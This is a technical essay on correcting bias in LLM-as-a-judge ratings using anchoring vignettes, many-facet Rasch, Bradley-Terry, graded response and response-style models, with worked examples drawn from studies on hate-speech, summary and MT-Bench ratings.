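*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a linear correction, which can shift and stretch the scale, with a neural network that can reshape the whole distribution. With 100 human-scored texts, the linear correction matched the human distribution better, and the two did equally well on individual texts. With 1,500 texts, the neural network was better on every measure. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), even a linear correction was unreliable with fewer than about 40 texts, because the 95% interval for its benefit included zero.

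Three vignettes are therefore unlikely to be enough to convert a judge's scores to human scores precisely. They may still reveal a large change in severity, as small sets of rescored essays did in Sunkavalli's audit. If people agree on the vignettes and the judge rates each one several times, the ratings should also be less noisy than those for the same number of randomly chosen texts, though nobody has measured how much this helps.

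### Separate calls or the same prompt

A judge could see the vignettes in its prompt with their agreed scores, instead of rating them separately. Research on people gives some support for this. King and colleagues recommended asking people about themselves before showing them vignettes. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, tested the opposite order in randomized experiments and found that seeing the vignettes first led people to define the scale in a shared way. They regard this as explaining the question better rather than biasing the answers.

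However, when Hopkins and King asked respondents to compare themselves directly with the vignettes, the answers became inconsistent and less informative. Asking a language model judge which vignette a text most resembles could cause the same problem.

The results for judges are mixed. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, including human-rated texts in the judge's prompt helped even when there were too few of them for a reliable linear correction. Examples alone were less successful in *Mining Causality* (2024), where GPT-5 played an econometrician and rated research designs from 1 to 5 after seeing others that experts had scored. Its raw scores still didn't match the experts' scale, and they tracked the experts' scores reasonably well only after the researchers converted them with a separate function.

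The score printed beside an example may also pull the judge's rating towards it. Psychologists call this bias anchoring, and it is unrelated to the purpose of anchoring vignettes. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with numerical answers, such as next Tuesday's price of a stock, along with a high or a low hint. The answers shifted in the direction of the hint in 151 of 162 comparisons. Telling the models to ignore the hint did not eliminate the effect.

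Those models are old, and they were making forecasts, for which a hint can contain useful information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a case closer to grading, in which judges can see scores from an earlier evaluation, and concludes that these scores compromise the judges' independence. A score for a different text may have less influence, but in the study by Li, Dou and colleagues, some judges gave scores close to the one assigned to a reference answer.

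A developer can separate the influence of an example's printed score from that of its text by changing only the score. If the target's score follows the printed score, the judge is copying it to some extent. If the target's score stays the same, any benefit comes from the example's text.

The source of the printed score matters too. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests prompts that contain a good example, a bad one, both, or one from another category. A language model scores the example. A scored example could make the judge more consistent across texts, but if the model that scored it were lenient, the score in the prompt would be lenient too.

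Adding any example to the prompt changes how the judge uses the scale, so vignette ratings collected without that example no longer apply. A developer who wants to use both examples and vignettes can keep the same examples in every prompt and have the judge rate different texts, separately, as vignettes. The vignette ratings then measure the bias that the examples did not correct.

There is little evidence on how to word examples for a judge. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, scored written survey answers from 1 to 5 by measuring their similarity to an example statement for each score. In a pilot with 17 cases, statements in everyday language beat formal labels by 29 percentage points. The method compares numerical representations of texts instead of prompting a judge, so the result offers only weak support for concrete vignettes.

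### Memory, self-preference and topic

The table shows how a correction can fail. In every row, the correct ratings are 2 and 4 for the vignettes and 3 for the target. The last column gives the target's position, converted back to the human scale.

| Situation | Weak vignette | Strong vignette | Target | Corrected target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is a point too severe on everything | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
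| Same judge, but it remembers the vignettes' agreed scores | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge adds a point to its own model's texts, which include the vignettes | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Same judge, but its model wrote only the target | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge is a point too lenient on the vignettes' topic and a point too severe on the target's | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A judge that saw the vignettes and their scores in its training data may repeat those scores while grading new texts by its own standard, which violates response consistency. If it does, it looks perfectly calibrated and the correction does nothing. Developers should keep vignettes private and occasionally test the judge on new ones of the same quality. Before replacing a set, they should have the same judge rate both the old and new vignettes so that scores from before and after the change stay comparable.

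Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor text from its own model, can break either assumption. If the judge's model wrote the vignettes, the judge rates their level higher than other judges do, and the correction lowers its scores for everyone else's work. If the model wrote only the target, the judge grades the target more generously than the vignettes, and the correction does not remove this bias. If people and several models each wrote vignettes at every level, the bias would show up as a difference between authors in the judge's ratings.

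A difference in topic can make the corrected score worse than the raw one. In the last row of the table, the judge's raw rating is one point too low and the corrected score is two points too low. This could happen with Llama 3.3 70B, which scored Portuguese essays too high and English ones too low. Portuguese vignettes would make it look lenient, and the correction would lower its English scores further.

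*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) calibrates each judge separately within each dataset, so it doesn't carry a correction from one task to another. Vignettes need the same separation. A developer can check whether one set covers two topics by having people score a few ordinary texts on each, much as King and colleagues used the eye chart. If the corrected scores match the human scores on one topic but are consistently too high or too low on the other, the second topic needs its own vignettes.

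## Models that estimate each judge's severity

Anchoring vignettes measure a judge's severity using a few texts whose level people have already agreed on. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989 for examinations marked by judges, instead estimates severity from ordinary ratings by comparing the scores that different judges give to the same texts. A facet is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the text, the criterion or the judge.

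### The model term by term

Let Pₖ be the probability that a judge gives a text the score k, and Pₖ₋₁ the probability of the next lower score. The model is:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds of the higher of the two scores. The right side has four terms:

- θ is the latent quality of the text.
- δ is the difficulty of the item, which for a judge is usually a criterion. If few texts score well on completeness, completeness has a high δ.
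- α is the severity of the judge. A lenient judge has a negative α.
- τₖ is the threshold for score k, or how hard it is to get k instead of k − 1.

All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) describes this version, in which all judges share the same thresholds, and another in which each judge has its own.

A pass-or-fail verdict has only one threshold. Suppose a text's quality exceeds the other three terms combined by 1 logit. The odds of a pass are then e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. A judge 1 logit more severe reduces the difference to 0 and the probability to 50%. For a much better text, with a difference of 4 logits, the same increase in severity lowers the probability only from 98% to 95%.

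Ratings behave the same way. If the thresholds for scores 2 to 5 are −3, −1, 1 and 3, a text for which θ − δ − α is 1 gets an average score of 3.5, and an extra logit of severity lowers that to 3.0. Near the top of the scale, the extra logit lowers an average of 4.7 only to 4.4. The model therefore keeps scores within the scale, whereas a constant shift in points would push some off the end.

If judges A and B rate the same text on the same criterion, the difference between their log-odds is:

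(θ − δ − α_A − τₖ) − (θ − δ − α_B − τₖ) = α_B − α_A

Because quality, difficulty and threshold all cancel, a developer can estimate how much more severe one judge is than another without knowing how good the texts are.

### Linking judges through shared texts

Linacre and colleagues applied the model to an examination for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue samples for the microscope. Each of 287 candidates completed 15 tasks. Three judges from a panel of 15 each scored five of a candidate's tasks from 0 to 3. The judges' severity ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits. The model estimated one candidate with 25 raw points at 0.43 logits and another with 33 at 0.41. These estimates are effectively equal, given a standard error of about 0.27, but a pass mark of 30 points would have failed the first candidate and passed the second. Most candidates' positions changed little, and the rank correlation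 between raw totals and corrected estimates was 0.976.

The correction worked because the judges rotated. If one judge had scored everyone on the first task and another had scored everyone on the second, a lower average on the second task could have been due to a harder task or a more severe judge, and no model could have separated the two effects.

Raw averages can be misleading for the same reason. A chapter by Eckes in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) analyzes essays that 18 trained raters scored from 2 to 5. Rater 10's average score was slightly lower than Rater 15's (3.48 against 3.58), but Rater 10 had weaker essays. The model estimates that on essays of average quality Rater 10 would have averaged 3.94 and Rater 15 would have averaged 3.32, which makes Rater 15 the more severe of the two.

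LLM judges are cheap enough that every judge can rate every text, as in Sunkavalli's essay audit. A severity model then ranks the texts exactly as their raw totals do, because each judge's severity affects every text. The model still estimates each judge's severity, but it improves the ranking only when different judges rate different texts.

A smaller design can work as long as the ratings form a connected network. *Judging Plans and Facets* compares a full set of 1,152 essay ratings with a reduced plan of 180 that still links all the essays, examinees and judges but gives less precise estimates. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* explains that when groups of ratings don't overlap at all, the analyst has to add an assumption to make them comparable. For example, if a developer has one judge grade January's chatbot and a newer judge grade June's, higher scores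 in June could mean that the chatbot improved or that the new judge is more lenient. Having both judges rate a sample from each month would separate the two explanations.

### The zero point and fit statistics

Even with a connected design, the data don't determine the scale's zero point. Adding 1 to every text's quality and every judge's severity leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to set the zero by convention. In the Council of Europe chapter, Eckes sets the average rater severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero, and does not constrain the examinees' average. A severity of 0 then means average for that panel, even if the whole panel is lenient.

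Fit statistics show whether a judge's scores vary as the model predicts. For each rating, the analyst subtracts the expected score from the observed one and divides by the standard deviation the model predicts. In the five-point example, the expected score is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so a score of 5 is 2.1 standard deviations above the expected score. Outfit is the average of the squares of these values. Infit averages the same squares but gives more weight to ratings with a larger predicted variance, which makes it less sensitive to a few scores far from their expected values.

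Both statistics should be close to 1. Linacre considers values from 0.5 to 1.5 useful, and other researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3. A high value means the judge is erratic, while a low one means its scores vary too little, perhaps because it overuses the middle of the scale or gives every criterion the same score. Neither statistic measures severity. The most severe of the 18 essay raters, for example, had an infit of 0.93.

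### Hate speech on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the model to ratings of hate speech. They used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items, from negative sentiment and insult to dehumanization and calls for genocide. Nine language models answered the same items. A high score means a more hateful comment, so a rater with low severity readily reports hatefulness.

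To compare the models with people, the researchers took 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each item at the values estimated from people, then estimated only the models' severity and the thresholds. All nine models were less severe than the median person, with severities from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about 3.6 times those of a rater with zero severity. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

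Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the nine models' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. The comments fell in much the same order as on the human scale, with a correlation of 0.916. But a developer with only the models' scale could tell that Llama reports hatefulness more readily than GPT-5.4, but couldn't tell that both report it more readily than most people.

A single severity estimate for each model was also too simple. The researchers added a term for each pairing of a model with an item, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but they were generally less likely to report dehumanization, violence or calls for genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both people and models said it called for violence, but 75% of people and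 11% of models said it called for genocide.

Putting the genocide item first and the sentiment item last made the four least capable models significantly more severe, dividing their odds of the more hateful answer by 1.31 to 1.84. Asking one item at a time mostly preserved the models' severity ranking, although MiniMax M2.5 moved from −0.40 to −1.03.

The models agreed well on the item about violence (0.758, where 1 is perfect), but they didn't use its answer options properly. The thresholds between the options were out of order. When a threshold is lower than the one before it, the option between them is never the most likely answer for any comment, so it adds little information.

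### Which summaries are hard to judge

Severity accounts for a judge's average, but judges can also struggle with particular texts. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured the variation in ratings that the severity model left unexplained. They used 1,600 computer-generated news summaries, rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated every summary, and the researchers added ratings from 17 small open language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

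The study fitted the Rasch model separately to the ratings from people and from LLM judges. For each summary and criterion, it then averaged the absolute differences between the observed and expected scores. This average, called residual hardness, is high when raters disagree in ways that the summary's quality, the raters' severity and the criterion can't explain.

| Raters compared | Rank correlation of estimated quality | Rank correlation of residual hardness |
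|---|---|---|
| All people and all LLM judges | 0.371 | 0.089 |
| All people and the seven largest judges | 0.408 | 0.039 |
| Experts and the seven largest judges | 0.688 | 0.092 |

Larger judges and better human raters agreed much more about quality, but not about which cases were hard. Cong and colleagues counted a case as hard if its residual was above the median for its group. By that measure, 74.7% of the consistency ratings were hard for the LLM judges and 50.8% for people. Coherence ratings were hard less often for the judges (34.8%) than for people (57.3%). These judges seem to have particular trouble checking a summary against its source.

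I wouldn't read the near-zero correlations as proof that people and judges find entirely different cases hard. Each human figure averages at most eight residuals, and only three for the experts, so it is noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The differences between criteria are stronger evidence because they average over 1,600 summaries each. A simple classifier could also partly predict which cases would be easy for people and hard for judges, using features such as the length of the source. Given one such case and one other, it would rank them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The classifier is too weak to be the only basis for choosing which texts a person should review.

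A panel of LLM judges can evidently measure something very precisely without it being what people mean by quality. In the study, separation reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, was 0.948 for the LLM judges and 0.859 for the people. If both panels had measured the same quality with independent errors, their estimates should have correlated at about √(0.948 × 0.859), or 0.90. The actual correlation was 0.37, though some of the gap comes from the crowd workers and the smallest LLM judges.

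### A model for comparisons

Severity cancels in a pairwise choice, but position bias and other preferences don't. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that one competitor beats another from the difference in their strengths. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add terms for three biases. If chatbot A's answer comes first and B's second, their model amounts to:

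log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + γ + β(L_A − L_B) + λ_A − λ_B

Here θ is a chatbot's quality and γ is the advantage of coming first. L is the length of the answer in standard deviations, and β is the judge's preference for length. The affinity λ is the judge's extra preference for a chatbot from its own developer. The position bias γ can also vary by judge. A joint version adds ratings, which the many-facet Rasch model handles, and uses both kinds of data to produce one estimate of quality.

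They fitted the joint version to MT-Bench. The last column gives the win rate each estimate would produce between two equally good answers.

| Term | Estimate | Reported 95% interval | Win rate between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming first | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 46% |
| One standard deviation longer | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | 54% |
| Same developer as the judge | +0.411 | none | 60% |

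Katoch and colleagues write that the first estimate confirms a preference for the second position, but the interval they report includes zero, so the result as printed doesn't establish a position bias. The plus sign on the upper limit may be a misprint, since a limit of −0.076 would put the estimate in the middle of its interval, as the length estimate is in its own.

More seriously, the affinity estimate can't separate favoritism from merit when there is only one judge. Suppose GPT-4 is the only judge and favors every OpenAI model by 0.4. Assuming no favoritism and adding 0.4 to each OpenAI model's quality would predict exactly the same results. Judges from several developers could separate the two, because they would disagree about the OpenAI models. Katoch and colleagues describe the data as GPT-4's judgments but also report variation across judges, so it is unclear how well their data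 could separate them. They also report that models from the judge's developer received the largest upward corrections, whereas removing favoritism should have lowered their scores.

The length term similarly assumes that length is unrelated to quality. If longer answers are better, a model that treats length as bias will penalize good answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this correction does more harm than good once quality and length correlate strongly enough. In its simulations, that threshold ranged from a correlation of 0.22 for a weakly biased judge to 0.60 for a strongly biased one. The paper recommends checking 40 reference labels before deciding whether to correct.

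Katoch and colleagues' corrected ranking had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.80 with the naive one, which means that, if there were no ties, the two rankings ordered 90% of model pairs the same way. Position bias could explain some of the difference, because Claude-v1's answers came second far more often than first, while Llama-13B's did the reverse. MT-Bench has no known true ranking, so the correlation can't show which ranking is better. In simulations where the truth was known, the corrected model recovered it from fewer comparisons in almost all settings.

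### Errors that all judges share

All these models estimate a judge's bias by comparing that judge with others, so they treat anything the judges share as a property of the text. A single judge's favoritism is an extreme case of this limit.

Suppose every judge on a panel adds sₙ logits to text n because of its polished style. In the Rasch model, the log-odds become:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = (θₙ + sₙ) − δ − α − τₖ

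Quality and style always appear together, so the model can estimate only their sum. If an accurate but plain answer has a quality of 1.0, and a polished answer with an error has a quality of 0.5 and a style bonus of 0.8, the polished answer scores higher, at 1.3. The fit statistics look normal because every judge's ratings match the model's predictions. Adding judges that give the same style bonus only narrows the interval around 1.3.

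The model's standard errors also assume that judges err independently. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes each rater as an independent expert, and *Violation of conditional independence in the many-facets Rasch model* (2021) lists ways this assumption can fail, including when raters score the same work. LLM judges' errors have more potential common causes than people's, since the judges may share training data and usually receive the same prompt. Choosing judges from different developers may not solve this, because mixing model families under one prompt did not make their errors independent in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

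*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) looks for an influence that model judges share but people don't. Contreras gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behavior and collected 2,500 of their answers to ordinary requests. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all the answers except those from their own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

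Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, meaning how well they adapt to the user and engage with the request, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. People and judges agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59. The link between the self-descriptions and the judges' ratings did not weaken after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks, possibly because the judges and the models describing themselves have learned similar ideas of what a good assistant is like.

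If all three measures reflected a single underlying quality, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation was lower, but with 25 models the interval for the shortfall includes zero. One uncorrected test found a significant difference between 0.53 and 0.18 (p = 0.04), but none of the other four traits showed a clear link between judges and self-descriptions. Contreras calls the result suggestive rather than established, which seems right to me.

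The study also found that judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, and people's at only 0.44, but most of this gap could come from having too few human ratings. The human averages had a reliability of just 0.31, and correcting for that noise by dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 gives a correlation of about 0.79.

### Adding human raters

Human ratings of the same texts give the severity model a reference point outside the panel of judges. The simplest benefit is a meaningful zero point for severity, which let Sachdeva and Boudol see that all nine language models reported hatefulness more readily than people did. People can rate just a sample of the texts, as long as it links their ratings to the judges' and resembles the texts that matter.

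Human raters can also expose an error that varies from text to text. The developer adds a term that applies only to LLM judges, for instance for the length of the text:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ + βHL

L is the length, and H is 1 for an LLM judge and 0 for a person. In a panel without people, H is always 1, so βL can't be separated from quality. With people in the panel, β measures how much more the LLM judges reward length than people do. Sachdeva and Boudol used similar terms for the group a comment targeted. All nine models were more likely to report hatefulness in comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and most were less likely to report it in comments about gay people.

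The human ratings are much less useful if the developer pools them with the judges' ratings. If eight people and 17 judges rated every summary, 68% of the ratings would come from the judges, and an error shared by the judges would still dominate the quality estimates. The developer can avoid this by fixing the quality of the shared texts at values estimated from the human ratings alone, but this requires enough human ratings to make those values precise.

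People share errors too, and if human raters also overrate polished writing, β measures only how much more the judges overrate it. Texts with planted flaws, like the experiment proposals that Ebadian and colleagues used, provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's ratings.

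## Models that separate quality from a judge's use of the categories

In the Rasch model, greater severity lowers a judge's scores on every text. A judge that avoids the ends of the scale scores strong texts too low and weak texts too high, so one severity number can't describe this pattern.

The table compares two judges, both with a severity of zero. Judge A has thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3, as in the earlier five-point example. Judge B's outer thresholds are −5 and 5, so a text has to be much weaker to get a 1 from Judge B and much stronger to get a 5. The last column gives the severity Judge A would need for its average to match Judge B's.

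| Quality of the text (logits) | Judge A's average score | Judge B's average score | Judge B's apparent severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 4.2 | +1.5 |

If a set contains as many weak texts as strong ones, the differences cancel, and a model with shared thresholds would estimate Judge B's severity as zero.

### Thresholds and discrimination

The graded response model, which Samejima introduced in 1969, gives the probability that a judge scores a text k or higher:

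P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive this formula from a model of rating similar to the threshold model for anchoring vignettes. The judge's impression of a text is the text's quality θ plus random noise, and the score depends on where that impression falls among the thresholds bₖ. A text whose quality equals b₅ therefore has a 50% chance of a 5. The discrimination a is high when there is little noise.

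The next table shows how three judges would score a text with a quality of 2. All three have inner thresholds of −1 and 1.

| Judge | Outer thresholds | Discrimination | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −3 and 3 | 1 | 1% | 4% | 22% | 46% | 27% |
| Avoids the ends | −5 and 5 | 1 | 0% | 5% | 22% | 68% | 5% |
| Noisy | −3 and 3 | 0.3 | 18% | 11% | 14% | 15% | 43% |

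The noisy judge gives so many 1s and 5s that a simple count would make it look like an extreme responder. Ratings from other judges reveal the difference, because the noisy judge gives some of its 1s to good texts.

In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) fitted this model to LLM judges, with separate thresholds and a separate discrimination for each judge on each criterion. The ratings covered 1,600 news summaries, 360 dialogue replies and 19,725 translated segments. Ahn drew 100 panels of five judges from ten models and compared each panel's combined scores with human ratings.

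Compared with a plain average of the judges' scores, separate thresholds alone changed the average rank correlation with people by −0.002 to +0.009. The full model, which also weights judges by their discrimination and uses correlations between criteria, gained 0.005 to 0.027.

The thresholds had a small effect partly because Ahn measured success by rank correlation. Every judge on a panel rated every text, and recoding a judge's scores without changing their order usually leaves the panel's ranking almost intact. A rank correlation can't show whether the recoded scores would work better with a pass mark.

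Separate thresholds also don't establish a response style. If a judge seldom gives a 5 for coherence, it may avoid 5s in general or apply a strict standard to coherence. Response-style models also assume that a judge's tendency to use or avoid a category is the same for every item.

### Two models of response style

A response tree, an approach that Böckenholt described in 2012, breaks a rating into a series of decisions. In the five-point version in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, the respondent first decides whether to give the middle score, then which side of the scale to use, and finally whether to go to the end. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of a score:

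P(5) = (1 − P(middle)) × P(high side) × P(extreme)

Suppose a judge scoring a text from 1 to 5 gives it the middle score 20% of the time. When it doesn't, it chooses the high side 75% of the time, and it then chooses the extreme score 10% of the time. The chance of a 5 is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1, or 6%. If another judge chooses the extreme score half the time but is otherwise the same, it gives the text a 5 30% of the time.

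The multidimensional nominal model keeps the rating whole. Bolt and Johnson applied it to response styles in 2009, and Falk and Cai published a more flexible version in 2016. Each category has a fixed weight for quality and for each style. On a five-point scale, the weights are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 for quality, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 for extreme responding and 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 for midpoint responding. With only the extreme style included, the model is:

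P(score k) is proportional to exp(qₖθ + eₖψ + dₖ)

Here qₖ and eₖ are category k's weights for quality and extreme responding, dₖ is the category's general popularity, and ψ is the judge's tendency towards extreme responding. A ψ of −2 lowers the log-odds of a 5 over a 4, and of a 1 over a 2, by 2. Judge B in the first table is therefore Judge A with a ψ of −2.

Suppose a judge gives five texts the scores 4, 3, 2, 4 and 5. The two models code them as follows:

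| Score | Tree: middle? | Tree: high side? | Tree: extreme? | Quality weight | Extreme weight | Midpoint weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | – | – | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A dash means the decision never came up, and the software treats it as missing data. This judge could have chosen an end of the scale four times and did so once.

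In most early trees, the trait being measured affects only the choice of side, so a 5 is no better evidence of quality than a 4. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) concludes that response trees are not ordinal models, because the probability of a category can depend on a different personal tendency at each decision. In grading, a 5 should mean better work than a 4, so quality has to affect the last decision too.

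In *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026) let the trait affect every decision. They fitted both kinds of model to 477 people's ratings of eight statements about how well they monitor their own thinking. The two models' corrected trait estimates correlated at 0.997 and 0.993 for the questionnaire's two traits, so the choice of model made almost no difference in this dataset.

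Researchers have also used response trees to model people who judge something other than themselves. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) fitted a tree to forensic examiners' decisions, and the tree fitted better than the ordinal models it was compared with. The study then used the tree to work out what an unbiased examiner would have decided on each item. These answers differed from the most common decision on 32 items, though the tree's better fit doesn't prove that they were right.

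### Telling style from quality

Suppose a judge rates only excellent texts and gives only 4s and 5s. With Judge A's thresholds, the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are θ − 3 + ψ. A quality of 4 with no response style and a quality of 3 with a ψ of 1 both give log-odds of 1, so these ratings can't separate them. The log-odds of a 4 over a 3 don't include ψ and could distinguish the two cases, but this judge never gives a 3.

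Reversing the question doesn't help, because the log-odds of strong over mild disagreement with "this answer is inaccurate" are again θ − 3 + ψ. To detect extreme responding, the developer needs texts and criteria that deserve scores across the whole scale. An extreme judge then gives too many 1s to weak texts and too many 5s to strong ones. Vignettes of known quality would also help, because they fix θ in advance.

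Ratings from other judges also help, because they too provide a separate estimate of each text's quality. But a panel can show only that one judge is more extreme than another, because raising every judge's ψ by 1 and lowering both popularity terms, d₁ and d₅, by 1 leaves every predicted probability the same.

A misspecified model can also confuse style with quality. *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models* (Merhof, Böhm and Meiser, 2024) reports simulations in which some tree models attributed the choice of an extreme category to style alone, although the trait also affected it. The style estimates then partly reflected real differences in the trait. A developer who used such a model on a batch of excellent essays could mistake an accurate judge for an extreme responder.

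Unused categories also need care. Meiser and colleagues analyzed eight statements, and nobody chose the lowest category for one of them. Their software treats the lowest category in the data as the bottom of the scale, so they had to shorten that statement's scoring pattern. For a judge that gives only 3s, 4s and 5s, the right pattern for extreme responding is 0, 0, 1. A pattern of 1, 0, 1 would count every 3 as an extreme answer. If a judge never gives a 1 or a 5, its ratings put no lower limit on ψ, and the estimate of ψ depends on the analyst's other assumptions.

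### How much the correction changes

Correcting for response styles often changes little in human data. In *Towards a deeper understanding of response styles through psychometrics*, Plieninger simulated questionnaire answers contaminated by extreme responding and acquiescence, analyzed them without a correction, and measured the resulting errors in statistics such as Cronbach's alpha and correlations. The errors were small to negligible in many situations but grew as the correlation between the trait and the response style increased.

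That correlation works differently for LLM judges, because quality is a property of the text and response style is a property of the judge. The two can't be correlated if every judge rates every text, but they can be if a developer replaces the judge partway through a project and the new judge, which uses the ends of the scale more, happens to receive the better texts.

The simulations also give less reason to trust absolute scores. With a pass mark of 4.5, Judge A would pass the strong text in the first table and Judge B would fail it.

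For individual people, the correction can matter more. Both models that Meiser and colleagues fitted moved trait estimates towards the average for the fifth of respondents with the strongest extreme responding, and away from it for the fifth with the strongest midpoint responding. Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Validity of Three IRT Models*, checked such corrections against outside measures. The corrected content scores were moderately related to a measure of the same content and unrelated to measures of response style, as they should be if the correction works.

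### Prompt variants as test items

Choi and colleagues applied the graded response model to one judge at a time. They treated four versions of the prompt as four test items that measure the same text. One version was the original, and the other three added typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each version had its own thresholds and discrimination, but all four shared the text's quality θ.

They tested seven models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The models rated news summaries, dialogue replies, chatbot answers and computer-generated or edited images, on 20 combinations of task and criterion. Four measures summarize the results:

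- Prompt consistency, C_V: for each version of the prompt, the researchers group the texts by score and average the variance of θ within the groups. C_V is the standard deviation of this average across the four versions, divided by its mean. Below 0.10 counts as consistent.
- Marginal reliability: the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error. Above 0.7 counts as acceptable.
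- Discrimination breadth: the gap in median θ between the texts with the highest and the lowest score, divided by the same gap for human raters.
- Distributional distance: how far the judge's distribution of θ is from the human one.

No model met the standards for both consistency and reliability on every criterion. On the summaries, GPT-4o met both standards on three of four criteria. On the images, reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96) but C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, so the models' measurements were precise with any one prompt but changed with the prompt's wording. More detailed instructions generally made the dialogue ratings more consistent.

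C_V can't detect every effect of the wording. If the typos raised every score by one point, each group would contain the same texts as before, so C_V would be zero. The thresholds would show the shift, but Choi and colleagues don't compare thresholds between judges, because judges use different numbers of categories. A judge that gives all five scores has four thresholds, but one that gives only 3s, 4s and 5s has two.

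They compare θ instead, because they take it to describe the text rather than the judge. However, they scale θ separately for each judge, to an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. A judge that scores everything a point higher than another therefore has lower thresholds but nearly the same θ values. This means the distributional distance can't measure leniency, although the paper suggests that a large distance can indicate it.

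The breadth ratio was above 1 for nearly every combination of model and criterion and reached 4.40 for the quality of edited images. Choi and colleagues take this to mean that the models register wider differences in quality than people do, but a judge that rarely uses the ends of the scale would produce the same result.

Suppose quality follows a normal curve and people give each of the five scores to 20% of the texts. A judge that ranks the texts in the same order but gives 1 and 5 to only 2% each has a ratio of 1.8, because its end scores go only to exceptionally good or bad texts. If the judge never gives a 1 or a 5, and gives 40% of the texts a 2 and 40% a 4, the ratio is 0.66. Because the measure uses the highest and lowest scores the judge gave, the ratio rises when a judge rarely uses the end scores but falls when it never uses them.

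The prompts may also have affected which categories the judges used. As printed in the appendix, the summary prompt sets a rating scale of 1 to 3 but then specifies an output from 1 to 5. The original dialogue prompt sets a scale of 1 to 5 for three criteria but then specifies 1 to 3.

Every model's median θ rose with the human score for the coherence of summaries, but leveled off or fell for the quality of one set of edited images. Correlations with human scores were between 0.2 and 0.5 on the text tasks and close to zero on the image tasks. Choi and colleagues conclude that rescaling may correct the text judges, but that the image judges may be measuring something other than what people mean by quality.

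### Reliability coefficients and the choice of texts

Choi and colleagues treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu, in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that this number also depends on how much the texts differ. In its simplest form:

reliability = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

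A judge can be equally accurate on two sets of texts but have a different reliability on each. If its errors have a variance of 0.25, its reliability is 0.80 on texts whose quality has a variance of 1, but 0.50 on texts that are more similar in quality, with a variance of 0.25.

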